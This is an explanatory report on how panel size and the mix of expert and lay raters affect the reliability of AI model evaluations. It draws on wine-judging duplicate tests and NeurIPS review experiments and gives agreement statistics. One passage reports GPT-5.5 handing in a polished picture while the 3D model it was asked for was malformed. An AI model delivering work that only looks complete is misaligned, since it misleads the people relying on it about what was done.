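# How panel size and the mix of experts and lay raters affect the reliability of model evaluations

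## What makes a panel's verdict on a model reliable?

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI model produces, such as an answer to a medical question, a translation or a set of building plans. Each thing they judge is an item, the people judging are raters, and the raters whose judgments go into one result form a panel. Some raters are experts, with training or professional experience in the item's subject. Others are lay raters, such as crowd workers or ordinary chatbot users. People still grade much of this work because a legal memo or an advertisement has no complete answer key, unlike a multiple-choice test, which software can mark.

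Suppose three doctors find that one model gives better medical advice than another. The developer will want to know whether three other doctors would have found the same. That depends on how many doctors are on the panel, who they are, what they have to decide and how the developer combines their scores. Wine competitions, scientific journals and judged sports faced the same question long before AI developers, and much of the best evidence on panels comes from them.

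### Scores, choices and rubrics

The simplest way to judge an item is to score it on a scale. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, uses such scores in its evaluation campaigns. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes Error Span Annotation as one of the two standard methods there. A rater marks each span of a translation that contains an error, then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. The marks only guide the score, so two raters who mark the same errors can still give 70 and 85. In the other method, MQM, raters label each error by type and severity, and the score is calculated from those labels.

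In a second form of evaluation, graders choose between two answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare models with human professionals on work from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation saw a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The test was not fully blind even without labels, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

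Choosing the better of two answers is easier than scoring each one, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that pairwise choice often gives higher agreement between raters than scores from 1 to 5 do. A generous rater and a harsh one can pick the same winner even if they would score it differently. However, a choice shows only which answer is better, and both may be unusable.

Raters can also check an item against a rubric, a written list of requirements. The research group Epoch AI did this with its own office work. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research, with one attempt at each and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The rubric listed the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of them on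 average, but it counts a 65% score as a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or revised such work from a person. The requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. In a newer round, reported in November, again none of six models met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

A rubric focuses every rater on the same criteria, which is a problem if those criteria are wrong. *RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced annotators choose between answers in 100 pairs, once with human-written rubrics and once with model-written ones. With the model's rubrics, their accuracy dropped to 61%, where guessing would give about 50%. The accuracy of Google's Gemini model on the same task fell from 83% to 54%. Two annotators are a very small sample, but the parallel drop suggests that the rubrics caused more of the errors than the raters did.

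### Repeatable and correct

People use "consistency" to mean several different properties. Self-consistency is how closely a rater repeats their own score when they unknowingly rate the same item again. Agreement is how closely different raters' scores match on the same item. Reliability is how closely a repeat of the whole evaluation, with new raters of the same kind, would reproduce the result. Validity is how well the result measures what it is meant to measure.

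Raters can agree with each other, repeat their verdicts later, and match a new panel's verdicts, yet still be wrong. The Remote Labor Index is a test in which people compare AI work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. In one project, a client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with a floor plan and photorealistic renders. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was untextured and malformed. To see those flaws, someone has to open the 3D file. Ten raters who looked only at the picture could all approve it, approve it again a week later, and be wrong both times. Ten new raters who also looked only at the picture would agree with them.

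AI judges, language models that score or compare model outputs, can be consistent and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that some judges reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a coefficient above 0.95, yet had a severe position bias, meaning they tended to favour an answer because of its place in the order.

*Position* (2025), a paper that treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social science measurement, argues that a measure shown to be valid in one context may not be valid in another. So a panel that judges the tone of customer service replies well may not judge tax advice well.

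### Random error, leniency and shared bias

A rater's score can miss the item's real merit for different reasons, and it matters which, because averaging over a panel cures only some of them. A simple model is

$$\text{score} = \text{merit} + \text{shared bias} + \text{leniency} + \text{random error}.$$

Random error varies from one judgment to the next, as when a rater's attention lapses. Leniency is a rater's tendency to score all items higher or lower than other raters do. Shared bias is an error that many raters on the panel make in the same direction.

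Suppose an answer deserves 60 out of 100, but its confident style raises every rater's score by 10 points. The first rater is 5 points generous and has a random error of −2, which gives 73. The second is 5 points harsh with an error of +3, which gives 68. The third is neutral with an error of −1, which gives 69. The average is 70. The differences in leniency and the random errors cancel exactly because the numbers were chosen that way, but the 10 points of shared bias remain. A bigger panel's average would fall close to 70 more consistently, so it would still be about 10 points too high.

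*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows the usual convention of treating random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. Leniency does not fit neatly into either category, because it is systematic within one rater but varies randomly between panels made up of different raters. If every rater scores every model, a harsh rater lowers all the models' scores equally and their ranking stays the same. But if different raters score different models, a model that happens to get lenient raters gains an unfair advantage.

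Statisticians can correct for this with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity (the reverse of leniency) separately from the quality of the items. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies one to ratings of hate speech, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. With $s_r$ for the severity of rater $r$, the second of these models is

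$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - s_r - \delta_d - \tau_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on dimension $d$ of the evaluation, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to get from score $c$ to the next one up. Being one unit stricter divides a rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 2.7, whatever the summary. The model only works if the raters are linked, for instance by items that several of them score. The equation has no term for shared bias, so if all the raters overrate a summary for its style, the estimate of $\theta_i$ will be too high.

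Shared bias is clearest when a panel is compared with a different kind of rater. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the errors marked by WMT's raters with those marked by highly skilled professional translators. The translators marked 90% of the errors that the WMT raters had found, but the WMT raters marked only 21% of the errors that the translators found. There is no answer key, and some of the translators' extra marks may be matters of taste. But if most are real errors, a panel made up only of WMT raters would miss many of the same errors and score the translations too high, and its own data would not reveal the problem.

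Someone can also introduce a shared bias on purpose. In capture, a party with an interest in a panel's result controls it by choosing the raters, pressuring them, trading votes or casting false votes. Raters on a captured panel may still show excellent agreement.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it flatters raters when one label is much more common than the other, because they will then often coincide by luck. In 1960 the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa:

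$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two raters label 100 answers from a chatbot as safe or unsafe:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
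| Rater A: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two raters agree on 90 of 100 answers, so their observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.90. Each says "safe" 90% of the time. If they assigned labels at those rates without reading the answers, they would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This low figure reflects their disagreement on the answers that matter for safety. At least one rater called 15 answers unsafe, but both did so for only five.

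If the same raters had agreed on 45 safe and 45 unsafe answers and disagreed on the other 10, each calling five of them unsafe, agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, and in extreme cases it is hard to use. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts the reasoning from court judgments, reports that raters' scores for the form of the summaries were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the scores fell in one category. Safety evaluations are often similarly lopsided, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected coefficients. A low kappa with high raw agreement may mean that the raters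 cannot tell safe answers from unsafe ones, or only that the test contained too few unsafe answers to show whether they can.

Many papers call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate". The label comes from a scale by Landis and Koch. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that they called their cut-offs arbitrary.

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. An ordinary correlation is not enough because it misses systematic error, such as one rater always scoring higher than another. *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, calls correlation coefficients useless for assessing such error. If one rater scores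 three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the raters are two points apart every time. The variance between the answers is 1 and the variance between the two raters' averages is 2, so the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33.

The consistency version ignores differences in leniency between raters and would be 1 here. It works for ranking models that all the raters have scored. The absolute version is appropriate when a model has to reach a fixed pass mark or when different raters score different models. Raters can also be treated either as the only ones of interest or as a sample from a larger group. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* treated its experts as a sample, which is the appropriate choice for questions about a second panel. Single-rater reliability, written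 ρ, is the expected correlation between two raters' scores of the same items.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect by chance. On a numerical scale, a gap of three points counts for more than a gap of one. In the safe/unsafe example alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it takes any number of raters and copes with missing ratings, which suits crowd work, where hardly anyone sees every item.

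### Fact, professional quality and preference

How much agreement to hope for depends on the question. Whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a drug is a question of fact, so the raters need to know the answer or be able to look it up, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train models, the philosopher Coyne (2026) describes such raters as a source of evidence. Their credentials matter, and measures of agreement are appropriate because the raters should reach the same answer.

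Whether a contract is fit to send to a client is a question of professional quality. Much of the standard is unwritten, and good practitioners disagree on borderline cases, so the raters need to be people who do this work. Sometimes the standard belongs to one organisation, as in Epoch's rubric, and the best rater is the person who can most faithfully reproduce that organisation's judgment. Coyne calls this role extension.

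Raters need no credentials to judge a matter of preference, such as which of two poems people like better. The panel should be a representative sample of the people whose preferences are being measured. Coyne distinguishes two reasons for listening to them. Their ratings may be evidence of what the population thinks, which a developer can weigh against other evidence, or the sample may have some authority to decide, as a small legislature would. In both cases Coyne considers kappa and alpha inappropriate, since the raters are there to represent a population that disagrees.

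For preferences, a panel's verdict is reliable if another panel would produce a similar result, even if individual raters often disagree. If 60% of a population prefers one of two poems, two people drawn at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But if two random panels of 500 people each measure the share that prefers that poem, their results will usually be within about six percentage points of each other.

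Real evaluations tend to mix the three. The experts in GDPval considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness, so their 71% agreement doesn't show how often a grader missed a mistake and how often two competent people had different tastes. Coyne advises splitting such a task into separate dimensions and choosing the raters for each. For a legal memo, that could mean having lawyers check the citations and clients judge which version is easier to follow.

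## How repeatable are the verdicts of expert panels in wine and peer review?

Organisers in wine judging and scientific peer review have tested how repeatable the verdicts of working professionals are, and have published the results. In wine, they serve a judge the same wine twice without saying so, which measures the judge's self-consistency. Conferences send the same paper to two separate committees. Because the committees have different members, this measures the reliability of the whole review process.

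### One bottle, three glasses

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed results from 2005 to 2008 at the California State Fair's wine competition, which secretly served its judges some wines three times. Each year, 65 to 70 expert judges were tested in panels of four. Each panel tasted a flight (a set of wines served together) of 30 wines that included three glasses from the same bottle.

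About 10% of the judges placed all three glasses of the same wine in one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Hodgson also used analysis of variance, which separates the variation in scores by source, and found that only about half of the panels based their awards solely on the quality of the wine.

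Pucilowski (2019), the competition's chief judge, describes the test in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years*. The organisers picked four wines at random for each panel and added two extra glasses of each to the same flight. He remembers most of these flights as having about 12 glasses, whereas Hodgson reports 30. The judges knew they were being tested but not how. Over eight to ten years, no judge graded all four wines consistently, giving the same grade to all three glasses of each wine.

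Only the original glass of each wine could win a medal, so luck affected the results. One Chardonnay won a double gold, while the same judges, in the same flight, gave its two duplicate glasses average scores of silver minus and bronze plus. The winery would have received a much lower medal if the organisers had labelled either duplicate as the original.

Other tests of wine judges have found similar results. In Robert Ashton's 2012 review, the average correlation between an experienced judge's repeated scores was about 0.5, lower than in the other professions he compared. If the two tastings are equally noisy, a correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variation in a judge's scores would not recur on a second tasting.

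Judges' inconsistency also limits how far they can agree with each other. If two judges had identical tastes, but each one's repeat scores for the same wines correlated at only 0.5, their scores would correlate with each other at only 0.5. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, found that correlations between pairs of State Fair judges in 2019 mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.7. So a good part of the apparent difference in taste between two judges may be noise in each judge's scores.

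The largest of these studies found the experts somewhat more consistent. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, collected scores from 571 people, three quarters of them winemakers, who attended an Australian wine assessment course over a 15-year period. They scored wines out of 20 in large flights that included hidden duplicates. About two thirds showed a statistically significant correlation between their first and second scores for red wines, but only half did for whites. This is a weak test of consistency, since significance means only that the correlation was unlikely to be zero.

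However, most of the tasters gave a wine much the same score twice, and most did so while spreading their scores widely. A judge who gave every wine 15 out of 20 would also be consistent, but the scores would not separate good wines from bad. Gawel and Godden suggest that the tasters were more consistent on reds because they could use the depth of colour as a cue. If they are right, some of the extra consistency came from judging colour, which is only partly related to quality.

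Gawel and Godden also combined the scores of three tasters. For red wines, the combined scores were more consistent than individual scores. The improvement was less clear for white wines, which individuals had scored less consistently than reds.

### Thirteen competitions

Different competitions often disagree about the same wine, as we would expect if single judges are this noisy. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) examined over 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medallists also received no award at another competition.

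Those two percentages are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem. Suppose every competition gave gold to 15% of its entries at random. A wine entered in four competitions would have a 1 − 0.85⁴ = 48% chance of winning at least one gold. If 40% of entries in each competition won nothing, a wine with a gold from one competition would have a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of winning nothing in at least one of the other three. Wines entered in enough competitions will get both good and bad results, and this would be true to a lesser degree even if the judges were fairly good.

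Hodgson's stronger evidence is that winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another. The number of wines with several golds matched the number expected if the competitions had awarded golds independently. One contest organiser called the findings "hogwash" (Los Angeles Times, *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*).

Some of the disagreement comes from the competitions' rules rather than the judges. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) compares the five top international competitions. A wine with 90 points earns a gold at Mundus Vini in Germany and a silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain. Mundus Vini gives medals to about 30% of entries, and the International Wine & Spirit Competition to 83%. Different thresholds alone can't explain Hodgson's result, though, because a wine that wins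 gold under a strict standard should still be more likely than average to win gold under a lenient one. Wineries may tend to enter only wines of similar quality in several contests, which would leave smaller differences for the judges to detect. Even so, a complete absence of correlation is evidence that the medals are unreliable.

The choice of jury also matters within a single competition. At the 2022 Citadelles du Vin competition in France, nine juries of five judges each tasted a different set of dry white wines, 124 in all. De Nicolò and Dubois rescaled the scores so that every judge's had the same average and spread. Of the 31 wines that would have won medals on the raw scores, 8 would not have won one on the rescaled scores. The new list is not necessarily better, because the rescaling assumes that every jury had equally good wines and so penalises a good wine in a strong set.

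They also estimated that two wines in the same jury had to differ by about two points on average for the difference to be statistically significant, even under the most lenient of the standard tests. A wine with 90 points is therefore statistically indistinguishable from one with 89, but if the threshold for gold is 90, only the first gets the medal.

### Testing and accrediting the judges

The obvious remedy is to find the consistent judges and use only them. Several people have tried.

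In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) proposed a weighted kappa of 0.7 between a judge's repeated scores as a minimum standard. Unlike ordinary kappa, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements, such as silver instead of gold, less than large ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in either his own study or Gawel and Godden's met this standard.

*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (Hodgson and Cao, 2013) describes a later test, which requires a judge to give similar awards to identical wines. The examiner chooses how many neighbouring awards count as similar, and Hodgson and Cao calculated the probability of passing by luck for each choice. Few judges passed when they applied the test to results from a major competition, and many of those who failed had long careers in the wine industry.

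A judge's consistency has to be compared with what guessing would produce. Suppose a judge picks at random among four possible awards (none, bronze, silver and gold). The chance of giving three glasses of the same wine the same award is 4/64, or about 6%. If the awards are also allowed to differ by one level, the chance rises to 22/64, or about 34%. About a third of guessers would therefore pass this easier test on one triplicate, but only about 1.4% would pass it on four in a row.

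A judge who gives every wine a silver will pass a test of self-consistency, however many repeats it includes. Pucilowski regards judges who award only bronzes and silvers as poor ones, because they avoid ever being wrong, but they would do well on such a test. An accreditation test should therefore also include wines of clearly different quality and check that the judge can tell them apart.

Pucilowski reports that no judge stayed in the most consistent 15% from year to year, while those in the bottom 15% tended to remain there. He concludes that there are no "Super Judges". That may be right, but each judge's yearly rank came from only four triplicates, so a very good judge could easily have dropped out of the top group by bad luck. He gives no figures for the bottom group. If that pattern holds, a short test is suitable for removing the worst raters but not for choosing the best.

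Weak judges can also be identified by comparing each judge's ratings with those of the others. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) did this for 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most of the correlations were strong and positive, but about 10% of the judges gave ratings that were indistinguishable from random numbers. This method needs no extra wine, but unlike hidden repeats, it can't distinguish a careless judge from one with unusual and perfectly stable tastes.

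Testing judges is still unusual. According to Pucilowski, the State Fair once required judges to pass a qualification exam but has since dropped it. Bodington (2025), in *Wine Stars & Bars*, describes hidden repeats of a wine within a flight as "extremely rare", so a competition usually has only one score per judge for each wine and cannot tell how much of that score is noise.

### Reviewing the same paper twice

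NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning, has tested its whole selection process twice. At least three reviewers usually score each submitted paper, and an area chair who oversees the reviews recommends whether to accept it. In 2014 the organisers picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random and had two independent committees review each one. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common.

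By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers suspected that the quality of reviewing had slipped. The new organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They duplicated 10% of the papers and randomly split each paper's reviewers and area chairs between the two copies. The reviewers did not know about the experiment. When authors received their first reviews, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

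| | Second committee accepts | Second committee does not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee does not accept | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees reached different decisions on 107 + 96 = 203 papers, or 23%. This was close to the 2014 figure, so decisions had not become noticeably less consistent as the conference grew. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after reading the reviews. Excluding those raises the disagreement rate to 27%.

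Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down, and the disagreement rate falls to 16% if such near misses count as agreement. The organisers later showed the chairs of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

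Some disputes did have a right answer and came from a reviewer's oversight rather than a difference in taste. For example, one committee might have found an error in a proof, or an earlier paper with the same idea, that the other had missed.

For 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee all agreed, but the two committees reached opposite decisions. An organiser who saw only one committee would have thought the decision was certain because its reviewers were unanimous.

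The experiment's one flaw was that researchers whose papers were duplicated knew they had two sets of reviews. Some put their effort into answering the more favourable set, and in 50 cases they replied only to the copy with the higher scores. This behaviour may explain why 22.7% of duplicated papers were accepted, compared with 25.8% of the rest. It may also have made the committees look slightly more inconsistent than they were.

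### Why a 23% disagreement changes half the list

Beygelzimer and colleagues also report that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had rerun its reviews. This figure and the much lower 23% disagreement rate both come from the same 203 papers.

The 23% is a share of all 882 papers, most of which both committees turned down. Those easy agreements keep the rate low. To find out how much of the accepted list would change, one has to leave them out. The two committees made 206 + 195 = 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of those cases the other committee had said no, which is 50.6%. In general, if the committees accept a share $a$ of papers on average and disagree on a share $d$ of them, then

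$$\text{share of accepted papers that would change} = \frac{d}{2a}.$$

The share of the accepted list that would change is the disagreement rate divided by twice the acceptance rate, which here is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 51%. With an acceptance rate of 50%, the same 23% disagreement would have changed only 23% of the list.

Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery would disagree on 35.1% of all papers, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. For the real NeurIPS committees in 2021, both figures were about 35% lower. This proportional improvement over chance is Cohen's kappa, so the reliability of their decisions was about 0.35.

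A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, again an improvement of about 35% over the 22.7% expected from a lottery. The difference between 50.6% and 14.9% reflects how few papers the conference accepts, not that committees are better at rejecting papers than at accepting them.

A stricter conference would have a less repeatable list of accepted papers. A paper near the top of one committee's ranking usually got there through a mixture of merit and luck. The merit is still there when a second committee scores the paper, but the luck may not be, so the second score tends to be closer to the average. A conference that accepts the top half would still accept most of its best papers after a small drop in their scores, but one that accepts only the top 3% would accept few of them.

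The effect is easy to calculate if the two committees' scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6, close to the 0.586 that Beygelzimer and colleagues measured for final average scores:

| Share of papers accepted | Papers on which the committees disagree | Accepted papers that would change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 23% | 22% | 48% |
| 10% | 12% | 61% |
| 3% | 4% | 74% |

As the conference becomes stricter, the disagreement rate falls but the accepted list becomes less repeatable. Someone who reported only the disagreement rate would think the process had improved.

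The real committees agreed less than this calculation predicts when they had to be most selective. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks, called orals and spotlights. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. They disagreed on fewer than 6% of the 882 papers, but about 89% of the selections would have changed if the other committee had decided. The chairs also consider whether a paper will interest a broad audience, which is probably harder to agree on than whether it is sound.

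Rare warnings were just as hard to repeat. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers were unsure what to flag. A safety evaluation that asks raters to flag rare dangerous answers could have the same problem.

### How many reviewers would be enough?

Cortes and Lawrence tried to explain the inconsistency by splitting each 2014 review score into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. After they removed leniency, individual opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

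With that much variation on a ten-point scale, the average of three reviewers' scores has a margin of error of about 1.3 points at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 20 reviewers. No conference could recruit that many for every paper, and a funding body whose reviewers differed as much would have the same difficulty with grant proposals.

Even 20 may be optimistic. Cortes and Lawrence's model predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, between averages of three reviewers' scores, well above the 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores. They compare 0.55 with 0.50 and consider the two consistent, but 0.50 is the model's figure for two individual reviewers. Their simulation of the conference, with three reviewers per paper, also predicts too much agreement: about 63% of accepted papers shared between the committees. They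 actually shared about half, which is close to the overlap of about 49% that a correlation of 0.55 would give.

One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers of the same paper influence each other. If one reviewer makes a persuasive but mistaken criticism and the others lower their scores, the model will attribute their agreement to the paper's quality. Agreement within the panel would then be a poor guide to what a second panel that never heard the criticism would decide.

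Discussion barely increased agreement between the two committees in 2021. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion, and 0.586 afterwards. A 2012 study of medical research grants by Fogelholm and colleagues, cited by Beygelzimer and colleagues, also concluded that panel discussion did not improve reliability. Discussion may still be useful, for instance when one reviewer points out an error that the rest missed, but it can also lead a panel to agree on a verdict that another panel would not reach. The State Fair handled this sensibly for most of Pucilowski's time there. Judges scored in silence and a clerk recorded the scores before the judges discussed and revised them, so the organisers had both sets.

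### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Neither wine judging nor peer review has agreed right answers against which to check its panels. For peer review, Cortes and Lawrence used citations as a substitute. Among 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, they found no significant correlation between review scores and citations seven years later (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers that they could trace to other outlets, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

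Citations are a crude measure of merit, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. However, Hodgson's judges were also more consistent about bad wines than good ones. Bodington's "vinegar axiom" is similar: even an unskilled judge can recognize a badly flawed wine. An expert panel is probably more reliable for rejecting bad candidates than for choosing a winner among strong ones.

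People who know a paper well also disagree about its quality. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about which of two papers was better roughly a third of the time. More careful reviewing may not remove this disagreement.

More consistency is not always desirable. Since every process makes some mistakes, Cortes and Lawrence argue that it may be better for different committees to make different ones, so that no type of paper is always treated unfairly. An author whom one conference treats unfairly can submit to another. The argument is weaker for a safety test that a developer runs once before releasing a model, since there may be no second committee to catch what the first one missed.

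### Hidden repeats and duplicate panels for AI

Both tests would work in almost any human evaluation of AI. An organiser can run hidden repeats by showing each rater some items a second time, and duplicate panels by sending a random share of the items to a second set of raters who know nothing of the first.

Repeat ratings need more care with text than with wine because a rater may remember a striking answer and repeat the earlier score. A wine judge has little to help them recognise a second glass of the same Chardonnay. Leaving several days between the two showings and using less memorable answers would help. If raters choose between two answers, the organiser can also swap the order of the answers the second time to check whether a rater favours whichever comes first.

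Some of a wine judge's apparent inconsistency may also come from real changes in the wine or the palate. Bodington lists palate fatigue, the aftertaste of the previous wine and exposure to air among the reasons two glasses from one bottle may taste different. An AI model's saved answer does not change between showings, so repeats give cleaner evidence about the rater. But people who read long answers all day do get tired, so the organiser should place repeats both early and late in a session to see how much fatigue affects the ratings.

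Developers can learn most by measuring both how often graders agree with each other and how often each grader repeats their own choices. The experts in GDPval, who compared AI models' work with that of professionals, agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each expert would have repeated their own choice 90% of the time, two experts with the same standards and the same rate of random slips would also have agreed about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreement would then have come from different standards, and the developer could clarify the instructions or accept that professionals differ. If the experts had repeated their own choices only 71% of the time, they might have had identical standards but found the task too hard or too tiring to grade consistently.

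A duplicate panel requires more reviewing, about 10% more at NeurIPS. In GDPval, where graders made 1,980 comparisons per model at over an hour each, duplicating a tenth of them would take about 200 hours of expert time per model. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of agreement. With 100 duplicated items and a true agreement rate of 77%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points. If only 20 of those items had passed the first panel, the estimate of how many would pass again would be much rougher.

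The second panel should differ from the first in everything that might change if somebody else ran the evaluation. NeurIPS gave the two copies of a paper different area chairs as well as different reviewers. An AI developer who recruits new raters but keeps the same rubric will learn whether the raters are interchangeable but not whether the rubric is right. Organizers can also influence both panels in the same way. Wine judges have told Bodington that competition officials asked them to give more gold medals, and a second panel that heard the same request would probably be just as generous.

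AI evaluation has a large advantage over wine judging and peer review because a developer usually wants an average over many items, while a winery cares about the medal for one wine and an author about the decision on one paper. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers but accepted almost the same proportion, 23.4% and 22.1%. If those papers had been the work of a single AI model, the two panels would have given it nearly the same overall score. Human panels would therefore measure a model's average quality more reliably than the wine and peer review results suggest, as long as their errors on different items are independent.

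This advantage shrinks when a developer uses the panel to choose individual items, such as the ten best answers out of a thousand for an advertisement or the few dangerous ones that need a fix. Choosing NeurIPS spotlights and raising ethics flags are similar tasks. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the raters share, but the organiser can check for one by including some items with known answers and seeing whether the panel gets them right.

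## How many raters does one item need?

To judge an individual item, a developer needs enough raters for the panel's average score to be repeatable. That number depends mostly on ρ, the correlation between two raters' scores, and it ranges from one for some questions to more than thirty for others.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose each rater's score is the item's merit plus a random error, and the raters' errors are independent. The sum of K raters' errors has K times the variance of a single error. Averaging divides that sum by K, which divides its variance by K². The error in the average therefore has 1/K of the variance of one rater's error. Merit is the same in every score, so averaging leaves it unchanged. With four raters, the variance of the error is a quarter of what it is with one rater, and its typical size is half.

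Now choose units in which one rater's scores have a variance of 1. Two raters' scores correlate only because both contain the item's merit, so merit makes up ρ of that variance and error makes up 1 − ρ. In the average of K raters, merit still contributes ρ, but error contributes only (1 − ρ)/K. The panel's reliability R is merit's share of the total:

$$R = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/K} = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}.$$

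The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910. R is the correlation to expect between one panel's averages and those of a second panel of K similar raters. If ρ is 0.4, three raters have a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. Solving for K gives the number of raters needed to reach a target:

$$K = \frac{R(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-R)}, \text{ rounded up.}$$

| Single-rater reliability ρ | Raters for R = 0.75 | Raters for R = 0.8 | Raters for R = 0.9 |
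|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.27 | 9 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each extra rater adds less reliability than the one before. If ρ is 0.27, the first eight raters bring reliability to 0.75, the next eight add 0.11, and another 16 add only 0.07. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 always takes about 2.25 times as many raters, whatever ρ is.

A developer who only wants a model's average score can use fewer raters per item and may do better to spend the money on more items.

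### How much ρ varies

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) had three people rate 80 sentences for coherence and for valence, meaning how positive or negative a sentence is. Single-rater reliability was 0.95 for valence and 0.86 for coherence. One rater would be enough for valence, and two would bring the reliability of the coherence ratings above 0.9.

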